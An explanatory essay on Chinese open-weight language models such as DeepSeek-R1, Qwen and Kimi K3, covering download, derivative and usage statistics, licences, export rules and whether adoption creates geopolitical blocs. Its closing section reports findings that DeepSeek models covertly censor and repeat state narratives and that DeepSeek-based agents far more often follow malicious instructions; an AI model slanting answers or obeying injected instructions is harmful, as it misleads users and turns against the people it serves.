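# Chinese open-weight AI models and the formation of rival blocs

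## DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and the claim that models form blocs

Chinese open-weight AI models are large language models that companies in China train and publish for anyone to download. The best-known families are DeepSeek, from a Hangzhou start-up of the same name, Qwen, from Alibaba, and Kimi, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Since January 2025, developers in many countries, including the United States, have built products on them. In the same period, Washington and Beijing have each launched an international grouping for AI, the US-led Pax Silica and the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Some analysts and officials now argue that which side a country ends up on will depend more on the models it builds on than on the agreements it signs.

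### Weights, services and apps

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. With a closed model, the file stays on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls. Customers send text and get text back, on terms the developer can change.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so a ministry with its own servers can download a copy and run it without sending documents abroad. The ministry can also train the copy further, on its own court rulings or on a language the developer neglected, to produce a new model called a derivative. It can keep the copy whatever happens to the company that made it. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Sharma (2026) grants that this is a real source of the models' appeal, because vendors lose control once the weights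 are published. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, counts the same loss of control among the risks, since the developer can no longer decide who has the model or how they alter it.

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, which also requires the developer to release the code and training data (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). DeepSeek's R1 doesn't meet the open-source condition because the company has not documented what it trained the underlying model on, according to the European Open Source AI Index. This is now common. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, found that most models people downloaded in 2022 came with some meaningful disclosure about training data, but by 2025 fewer than 40 percent did. Without the training data, users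 can copy and modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, so they have to wait for the lab to make the next one.

The name "DeepSeek" covers a set of free downloadable weights, a paid service and a free chatbot app, and much of the argument about Chinese AI does not distinguish between them. DeepSeek (2025) listed the three separately in its release note of 20 January 2025. The paid service was an API, which lets a customer's software send text to DeepSeek's servers. It charged $0.55 per million tokens (word fragments) of fresh input and $2.19 per million tokens of output.

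Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or API sends text to a company in China and loses access if that company ends the service, while running the weights independently avoids both problems. Firms can also rent the model from a third party. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Microsoft, Google and Amazon quickly put R1 on their own clouds, so a customer could run a Chinese model and deal only with an American company. Some of the first government restrictions targeted the app. The World Economic Forum (2025) noted that February that Taiwan and Australia had moved to ban it from government devices, but such bans don't affect copies of the weights on someone's server.

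### The release of DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI already sold a closed model of this type, o1. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the work, and invited readers of its release note to "distill & commercialize freely".

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model of that name. The team started from an existing DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. They gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check, sampled 16 attempts at each, and reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of their group. At this stage they used no human examples of good reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics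 contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training. The resulting model's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so the team added rounds of training on curated examples to produce R1.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics (% correct) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (percentile among humans) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
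| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults (% resolved) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science (% correct) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages (% correct) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions (% correct) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek's claim that R1 is "on par with OpenAI-o1" is fair for mathematics and contest programming but generous for factual recall. The o1 scores in DeepSeek's comparison come from OpenAI's own reports, because Guo and colleagues had trouble reaching o1's API from mainland China, so small differences between the models' scores mean little. VentureBeat reported that o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times what DeepSeek charged.

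A model with 671 billion weights does not fit on an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek also released six smaller ones, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. It made them by distillation, training existing small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own larger model. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. The release that began the worry about Chinese base models therefore also included derivatives of an American one, which complicates any attempt to divide the world into blocs by the ancestry of its models.

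According to eNCA's *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts Silicon Valley*, the release of DeepSeek-R1 drew little attention at first because it fell on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, which DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) describes as the largest one-day loss for any company in US history.

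R1's low cost frightened investors, who had priced Nvidia on the assumption that good models need enormous numbers of chips. The often-quoted figure of $294,000 is the price of 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each, and it covers only the reasoning training described above. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds roughly $6 million for the underlying model. DeepSeek disclosed the $294,000 figure only months later, with the version of the paper that appeared in Nature, so it cannot have affected share prices in January.

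R1 startled governments for a different reason. It was a strong model from a country under chip controls, and nobody could recall the copies. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with those rules.

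### Qwen passes Llama, and Kimi K3

Hugging Face, the company that runs the main online library of open models, reports in *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) that China's AI industry still largely centred on closed models when R1 appeared. R1 changed the incentives for other firms. Its published method meant they did not have to train a reasoning model from scratch, and its licence let them put the result straight into products. Baidu, the search company, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

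Qwen gained the most reach, overtaking Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of open models on Hugging Face. Developers have since made over 200,000 derivatives of it, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). American developers have also built on Chinese models. In November 2025 the US company Deep Cogito released a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3, and Hugging Face called Deep Cogito's model the leading American open-weight model.

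Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai, and published the weights on 27 July. Sharma cites independent measures that place K3 within one generation of the best US models. Chip shares in the United States and South Korea fell sharply again. Lim and Wen attribute this partly to investors contemplating a second "DeepSeek moment".

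Stanford HAI notes that in 2023 many Chinese labs built their own models on Llama, an American model. Within about two years, the leading labs no longer needed it. Using Llama does not seem to have brought them any closer to Washington.

### The claim in three steps

People suspected China of giving models away for strategic reasons before R1 was released. *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, an opinion piece in The Hill written before Trump's second term began, described signs of a strategy of "wielding open technology to create global dependencies". Lim and Wen give the current version of the argument, in which the stakes are whose stack the world runs on (the chips, cloud computing, models, software tools and applications that an AI service needs), who sets the rules, and who gains leverage over the countries that come to depend on that stack.

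Taken apart, the argument runs like this:

1. Countries use a supplier's models.
2. Use becomes dependence on that supplier.
3. Dependence becomes political alignment with the supplier's government.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. People often present evidence of use, which is the easiest to collect, as evidence of alignment.

Actual use is harder to establish than one might assume from download charts. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model privately, so no central source has complete data, as Stanford HAI points out. Just Security, which treats Qwen's derivatives as a measure of "ecosystem power", concedes that downloads do not by themselves amount to products, revenue or deployment in companies. For the claim that models form blocs to hold, a country's ministries, banks and telecom operators would first have to run important work mostly on Chinese models.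 Students downloading Qwen, or a national lab maintaining both a Chinese and an American base model, would not be enough.

Users depend on a supplier when losing it would hurt, switching would take a lot of money, time and lost work, and there is no good substitute. Open weights are an unusual way to create dependence because the user keeps the file. Any dependence has to come from the need for the next release, the cloud service and chips that come with the model, or a generation of engineers who know only one model family's tools. Kaffee and Longpre think the most widely adopted open models will set technical defaults and determine which languages get good support. They also observe that leadership in open models can change within a single model generation. Defaults that can change that quickly seem unlikely to create lasting dependence, unless the services, chips and skills around the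 model change much more slowly than the model does.

People who claim that models form blocs argue least for the step from dependence to alignment. Alibaba and Moonshot are companies, while alignment is something a government wants. To use dependence as leverage, Beijing would have to be able to make its labs withhold something and be willing to bear the commercial damage. The dependent government would then have to prefer giving way to finding another supplier. Alignment could also develop without any threat if officials who work with Chinese systems for years come to favour Chinese standards. In either case, governments already close to Beijing may choose Chinese models for that reason, so a map of Qwen users would not show whether adoption led to alignment or alignment led to adoption. Evidence for the claim would be a government that changed its position after adopting the models, and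 for reasons connected with them.

The claim that models form blocs can be tested if a bloc is a group of countries that share a main technology supplier and a set of rules, and that limit their cooperation with the rival group. If a bloc were just the set of countries that use more Chinese models than American ones, the claim would be true by definition. The limit on cooperation is the hardest condition to meet. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, so membership of either body doesn't prove that a bloc exists. Evidence of a bloc would be a country turning down a contract or a data-sharing deal because the other side offered it. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that policy can separate hardware supply chains, but that software crosses any boundary and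 so prevents a complete split. If so, blocs could form around chips rather than models.

### Soft power, compounding position, or hedging

In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) treat open models as a means of soft power, the ability to get one's way by attraction instead of force or payment. They compare the two governments' AI action plans, find that both call for open models, and ask how developers on each side use openness to gain influence. They advise Washington to support an open-model ecosystem at home, adjust export controls, and give firms a reason to choose permissive licences. In an earlier War on the Rocks article, Daniels described the Chinese side as combining strong performance and fewer barriers to adoption with an apparent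 intent to embed Chinese technology in developing countries' AI stacks. Attraction does not require the middle step of the chain, since a country can admire a supplier it could easily leave. But a supplier can also lose that admiration when another good model appears, and plans and release strategies are evidence of what suppliers want, not of what adopters do.

Sharma emphasizes dependence. She thinks being the base layer of other people's work is a position that, "held long enough, compounds", although she expects no country to win outright and calls today's dependence shallow.

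Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, a column for the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, rejects the idea of two camps. She argues that states manage dependencies across the whole stack, from critical minerals to legal norms, and will not choose sides. WAICO and Pax Silica recruit "from different levels of the same supply chain", so a government can join both without contradiction. On this view, a Chinese base model is one dependency among several, and a country can offset it with American chips or a European cloud. But this works only while the suppliers tolerate it. Washington could make access to chips conditional on dropping Chinese models, or Beijing could tie its best weights to its own hardware. A government that had balanced one level against another would then face the choice Shkurti Özdemir thinks it can avoid. Sharma also sees adopters hedging, and the two disagree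 mostly about how long hedging will remain easy.

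## Who uses Chinese models, and where

In February 2026, 70 percent of new derivatives of the leading open language models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese base models. In the first half of 2026, researchers with no visible tie to China who relied on a single model family chose a Chinese open-weight one about 9 percent of the time. Both figures come from careful work, but the first makes Chinese models look dominant and the second makes them look marginal. The available measures cover developers, scientists and people who use chatbots. There is no good public count of which models ministries, banks and telecom operators run.

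### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face and assigns each to the region where its maker is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, Chinese models had 97 million and American models had 177 million.

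Hugging Face's own count from August 2026 is more lopsided. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, gives the 2026 totals as about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is 3 billion, which includes other platforms such as China's ModelScope. That figure is hard to compare with others because CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total, while Fortune (2026) reports it as the total for six months.

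A download is a request for a model's files, often made by a machine. Many software teams run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code. For each test, a new server starts up, downloads the model, checks that the program still works, and deletes everything. A team that does this fifty times a day can add fifty downloads without anyone asking the model a real question. Hugging Face now publishes monthly data on coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision, because they too regularly access its library.

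Lambert and Brand warn that download counts are most inflated for small models, which suit automatic tests because they need little computing power. Qwen's lead is also largest among small models. In May 2026 the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, had 108 million downloads. DeepSeek-R1, which is more than a thousand times larger, had just under 25 million.

Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from that copy adds only one to the count, and cloud companies that keep their own copies have the same effect. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trend holds despite these problems, because the other usage data they found shows the same trend. They seem right about the direction, but I would put little weight on the size of the gap.

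Results are more mixed among larger models, which fewer people download for tests, and a good American release can still find users quickly. Lambert and Brand compare each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B reached about 20 times that benchmark six months after release, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the benchmark. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also reached 20 times the benchmark after a month.

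Derivatives are better evidence of commitment, because someone has had to adapt the model. Lambert and Brand identify the base model from a label on each upload and ignore derivatives with five or fewer downloads. By this measure, China's share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69 of China's 70 percentage points. The 70 percent figure may be unusually high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, and Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share since May 2025 at 40 percent or more.

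Total derivative counts are less one-sided. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. It put Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta, so Google and Meta together have almost as many as Qwen. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, and the Takshashila Institution gives a figure of over 200,000. Hugging Face's count seems the most reliable of the three, because the company runs the model library. Hugging Face also found that developers added a steady 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through July, so the lead does not depend only on new model launches.

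These totals don't show where the users are. The regional shares reflect where the models' makers are based, and a Qwen derivative could come from any country. Figures for South Korea partly fill this gap. Of 1,845 models that developers published there from January to August 2026, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models and 35.9 percent on American ones. Chinese models were the most common base even though South Korea belongs to the US-led Pax Silica and its government is funding domestic models.

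### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one account. It records how much text each model processes, so downloads alone don't count. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed there rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026.

That percentage excludes closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most used open models each month, so the percentage also excludes less-used open models. Meta's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August because Llama had dropped out of the top ten, even if some people still used it.

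Even a complete record of OpenRouter traffic would be a poor guide to worldwide use. Its customers are developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily. It excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI, rent a model from their usual cloud provider or run the weights themselves. Counting tokens also gives more weight to long outputs, so one busy coding tool can count for more than thousands of people asking short questions.

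Marketplace data show that such developers switch models quickly. DeepSeek had 75.6 percent of the open-model tokens in June 2025 and 31.1 percent in January 2026. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2 percent by January. Because both companies are Chinese, the national total doesn't reflect switching between them.

Some American companies use Chinese models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, built its Composer model on a large Chinese one. In *Microsoft DeepSeek*, Constantin (2026) reported in June that Microsoft was considering running a DeepSeek model on its own servers to cut the costs of its Copilot Cowork product. The companies wanted a capable model they could adapt or run cheaply, and neither case suggests that they are moving closer to China politically.

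### Scientific papers

Scientists usually name the models they use and their employers in their papers, so a model can be linked to a place. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. Software then filtered out false matches (such as most uses of the word "solar", which is also the name of a model), passing mentions, and statements that researchers had used a chatbot to polish their prose. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research itself.

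About 60 percent of these papers use several model families, often to compare them. Including Qwen in a comparison doesn't show that the authors prefer it, so Dunivin focuses on papers that use only one family. Among these, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026, while Qwen's share reached 22 percent. Dunivin then classifies papers by their first and last authors and estimates how likely each group of authors was to choose a Chinese open-weight model, adjusting for publication date and research field.

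| Authors | Chinese open-weight models, 2023 (%) | Chinese open-weight models, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one at a Chinese institution | 2.2 | 37.1 |
| Chinese-named author, no Chinese institution observed | 0.6 | 15.4 |
| No observed link to China | 0.3 | 9.2 |

Use of Chinese models in the last group grew quickly, from almost nothing to nearly one paper in ten. But the group used other open-weight models twice as often, in 18.5 percent of papers, which leaves about 72 percent for closed models. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than papers from this group to use non-Chinese open models. Dunivin infers that a general preference for openness cannot explain the Chinese pattern, and suggests that price, language, access and institutional support may all contribute, though their effects cannot be separated with these data.

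The main weakness is missing information about authors. Dunivin could identify a country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone. Papers using open-weight models were more likely to lack this information than papers using closed ones, even among authors without Chinese names, so 9.2 percent is probably somewhat low. Publication also takes time, so a paper from early 2026 may reflect a choice of model made much earlier. Still, the true figure would have to be several times higher to come close to the 70 percent share of new derivatives.

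Dunivin's study, from the University of Stuttgart, itself used both American and Chinese models. It used an OpenAI agent to compile the list of model names and a DeepSeek model to label the passages that trained its filters.

### Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek use

The most quoted figures on use by the general public come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). It estimates DeepSeek's market share in individual countries and puts DeepSeek use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Shares in North America and Europe were low. Republic World (2026) adds Microsoft's figure for Iran. The last column of the table, from Microsoft's earlier method paper, gives the proportion of working-age people who use any AI tool.

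| Country | DeepSeek's market share (%) | Working-age people using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89 | 15.4 |
| Belarus | 56 | 7.6 |
| Cuba | 49 | 5.7 |
| Russia | 43 | 7.6 |
| Iran | 25 | 9.6 |

Outside China, DeepSeek's large market shares are in countries where few people use AI. If 56 percent of AI users in Belarus use DeepSeek, they make up only about 4 percent of the country's working-age population.

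*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang et al., 2025) explains how Microsoft counts AI users. The company uses diagnostic data from Windows users, mostly on desktop computers, to find the proportion who visit any of 19 listed AI services. It multiplies this by an estimate of how many people have such a computer, then scales the result up for phones using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

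Each stage can distort the result, and the first is a particular problem for the countries in the table. Misra and colleagues caution that their data is limited for Russia, Iran and, in part, China. Their list of services also omits Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, so their figure of 89 percent for DeepSeek's share in China is probably too high.

In Africa the estimates may instead be too low, because a method based on desktop computers may miss many people who use DeepSeek on their phones. According to ClickOrlando (2026), Microsoft found that DeepSeek tended to be common where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. The published figures for African countries also conflict. Republic World reports 11 to 14 percent for a group that includes Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, while the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is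 winning AI race outside the west* reports 18 percent for Ethiopia and 17 percent for Zimbabwe. In the method paper, Misra and colleagues had too little data to estimate AI use in Ethiopia separately, so they pooled it with seven other countries.

Microsoft also has an interest in the answer. It sells a rival chatbot, Copilot, has banned its employees from using DeepSeek, and would gain if Washington did more to help American companies sell AI abroad. That is a reason to check the method, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The low shares in Europe and North America also do little to support an alarmist case. The more practical problem is that the numbers are old. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) has no new DeepSeek shares, although it found that AI use in Belarus, Iran and Russia had grown by about a quarter or more since the first half of 2025.

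### Does use lead to alignment, or alignment to use?

Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread to both its open licence and its free chatbot, but Microsoft's data mainly covers the chatbot. DeepSeek's website would work the same for someone in Minsk if the company had never published its weights, and a Belarusian ministry running R1 on its own servers would not appear in the data. The consumer figures are therefore weak evidence of whether open weights, rather than a free product, win users for China.

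The figures are even weaker evidence that using Chinese models aligns a country with China. Microsoft notes that DeepSeek's share is highest in countries where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. Cuba and Belarus were on bad terms with Washington long before DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025. Poor relations lead to sanctions or blocked websites, which keep American chatbots out, so people use what remains. This could happen even if the chatbot never changed a government's policy.

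Countries where people can choose freely between American and Chinese services offer a better test. In South Korea, Microsoft found minimal use of DeepSeek and the second-largest number of ChatGPT subscribers in the world, after the United States. Yet Chinese models are the most common base for the models that South Korean developers publish. The country's membership of Pax Silica is consistent with its chatbot subscriptions but not with its developers' choice of base models.

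African countries may be more informative in the long run. Many aren't firmly aligned with either bloc, and DeepSeek has reached them partly through Huawei's promotion and deals with telecom companies, so adoption there could come before any political shift. For now, DeepSeek's estimated share in these countries is mostly in the teens, but Microsoft has the least data there.

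## How using a model could become dependence on its supplier

A supplier can use a customer's dependence as leverage only if it has something to withhold, and the developer of an open-weight model has already handed over the model file. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a downloaded model stays usable even if its developer changes the terms for newer versions. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* describes this as the attraction of the Chinese approach, because American firms rent out their best models on terms that a US president can change.

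Dependence would therefore have to come from the work users have put into adapting the model, their need for the next version, the chips and cloud services around it, or their trust in its answers. In each case, users who are cut off can switch to another model or keep using the old copy, so the supplier cannot threaten them with more harm than the less disruptive of those two options would cause.

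### A ministry that wants to leave Qwen

Suppose a justice ministry has trained a Qwen model on its court rulings to draft case summaries for clerks. An American open-weight model now looks better, and the ministry is considering switching to it.

Much of what the ministry built carries over to a new model. It owns the court rulings, the example summaries and the test cases it uses to check drafts. The software that connects the model to the clerks' screens needs little change, because common serving programs give different models the same interface. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, for instance, gives instructions for running the model with two such programs and calling it in the format OpenAI uses for its service.

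The ministry cannot reuse its adapted weights, because training made small changes to Qwen's numbers that are useless in a model with a different structure. It has to repeat the training on the new model, rewrite the instructions that its staff refined by trial and error, tune the model to run efficiently on its servers, and test everything again. The table gives assumed costs for this move and for an upgrade to a newer Qwen, which would also require new training.

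| Task (all figures assumed) | Move to an American base | Upgrade to a newer Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the training | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Engineers' time | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Testing and security approval | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Running old and new systems side by side | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $190,000 |

If the American model saves the ministry $15,000 a month compared with the old Qwen, the move pays for itself in about 17 months. The ministry should move if it expects to keep the new model for two years, which would save $360,000, but not if it expects to replace it after one year, which would save only $180,000.

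Once the old Qwen needs replacing anyway, moving to the American base costs only $60,000 more than upgrading. Even if the move saved $5,000 a month compared with the newer Qwen, the ministry would recover that difference within a year. On these assumptions, the ministry is most tied to Qwen just after it finishes an adaptation and least tied when its next upgrade is due.

Extensive adaptation and a shortage of engineers could both make the tie stronger. AfriqueQwen-14B, for example, is a Qwen derivative that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. Rohozinski cites it to show what open weights allow, but somebody would have to repeat that work to move to another base model. Engineers may also be scarcer than money. If a government has 20 systems to move and one team that needs three months for each, the move will take five years.

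The most concrete public evidence of how hard it is to switch models comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. The committees had questioned three American companies. One of them, the food delivery company DoorDash, said it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one model, embedded in a larger system, could take DoorDash up to six months to replace. DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

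DoorDash gave these estimates to lawmakers who were looking for signs of dependence, so it had a reason to make switching models sound easy. It also has more engineers than most ministries. Still, its worst-case estimate is six months, and the company could keep using the old model in the meantime.

Users may also not know they are using a Chinese model, which would keep them from replacing it. Cursor's Composer 2, for instance, was built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but this became public only after an outside developer discovered it. The committees want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

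### Licences, export rules and the next release

Sharma thinks adopters depend on the supplier for the next release, because a country that cannot keep up drops out of the race. On this view, a lab gains power over its users when they come to expect an improved version and nobody else offers an equal one.

A lab can tighten its licence terms from one version to the next while still publishing the weights, as Moonshot has done. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, the company asked only that very large commercial products display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The K3 licence also requires a business that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models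 exceeds it.

The clause exempts internal use, such as a ministry running K3 only for its own staff. But K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run it on their own hardware. Most will rent it from a host, and most hosts need Moonshot's agreement. In early talks in August 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The model's size thus gives Moonshot back some of the control it gave up by publishing the weights.

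Alibaba already keeps some models closed. When it released Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, in September 2025, it offered the model only as a service, while continuing to publish the weights of smaller ones. A ministry that built on those smaller models would have to become an Alibaba customer to use the best Qwen model.

The Chinese government could also restrict the next release. In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The officials discussed limits on both open and closed models, though *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reports that any limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect.

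On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through an API (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said AI companies could continue to commercialise their models "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

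The proposed rules would regulate copies of the models, which users can keep, but exempt APIs, which a supplier can cut off. Strict enforcement would therefore push foreign users towards APIs, the kind of use that makes them most dependent on the supplier.

How much leverage Beijing would gain from restricting AI models depends on how quickly labs elsewhere could replace them, a period the Takshashila Institution calls the compensation delay. If those labs needed only a few months, developers would switch and Alibaba would lose cloud business to Amazon and Microsoft. If they needed 12 to 18 months, Beijing could bargain with countries that had built on Chinese models. The Takshashila paper notes that China never restricted exports of solar panels, another market it dominates, because doing so would have handed customers to competitors. The paper forecasts that gradual restrictions on AI models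 will begin around late 2028. Beijing published its proposal ten weeks after the paper, so restrictions may begin earlier than that.

The alternatives are currently weaker. In the independent ranking that the House committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. That gap matters to a company competing on the quality of its coding tool, but a ministry summarising court rulings may not need anything better than the tenth-best model, or than the Qwen model it already uses.

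### Chips and cloud services

In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used an unusual number format, which it said it had designed for the coming generation of Chinese chips. Models often store their weights as short, imprecise numbers, grouped in blocks that each have a scaling factor. DeepSeek's format allows only powers of two as scaling factors, which simplifies the chip's arithmetic. When DeepSeek released its newest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day.

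Sharma thinks this could be the start of a Chinese equivalent of CUDA, Nvidia's software, which so many engineers have built on that leaving Nvidia is expensive. If popular models always ran first and best on Chinese chips, buyers would have a reason to choose those chips. But she also notes that moving a Chinese model to US chips takes "days, not years". The number format is also a weak barrier, because a 2023 industry standard that Nvidia and Microsoft helped write uses the same kind of scaling factor, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support that standard.

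A buyer can move a model in those few days, but a government that has filled a data centre with Huawei chips cannot swap them for Nvidia's in a week. Chinese labs prepare their models for Huawei's chips on launch day, while American labs have little reason to do so. The chips would then tie the government to Chinese models, whereas the argument about model-based blocs assumes that the models come first. For now, the performance of Chinese chips limits how many governments will end up in this position. The Takshashila paper puts Huawei's Ascend chips at about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, an older product, when running models.

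Cloud services are a more established way to make money from free weights. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open-source AI benefits the company by creating demand for training and running models, both of which Alibaba Cloud sells. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. The Takshashila paper credits much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen, but the growth rate covers the whole cloud business, including customers inside China.

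Foreign users can easily move Qwen to other servers. Airbnb runs customised versions of it on US-based servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. The Takshashila paper accepts that cloud growth and the number of derivative models do not amount to lock-in, and says true lock-in has not yet happened.

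Free Chinese models may weaken American leverage more than they create Chinese leverage. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that cheap Chinese alternatives undercut the market for American AI services and reduce the influence Washington would otherwise have as the world's technology supplier. American influence could shrink in this way even if no user came to depend on a Chinese supplier such as Alibaba.

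### Political content in the answers

A model trained in China may answer questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen the way the Chinese government wants. The House China Select Committee reported that DeepSeek's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

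CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models embeds the Chinese Communist Party's ideology in foreign systems even if Beijing does nothing. According to The Washington Times (2026), CNAS thinks the models' alignment with that ideology is deepening with each new model. The newspaper also quotes CNAS's figure that agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, but that measures security, not political content.

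Slanted answers from a model would matter most if officials didn't notice them. A foreign ministry that used Qwen to brief diplomats on the South China Sea could absorb Beijing's framing over several years, even if Beijing never threatened it or signed a contract with it. The risk is much smaller for a model that sorts tax forms. Officials who notice the slant have a reason to switch models, and the slant itself doesn't make switching harder.

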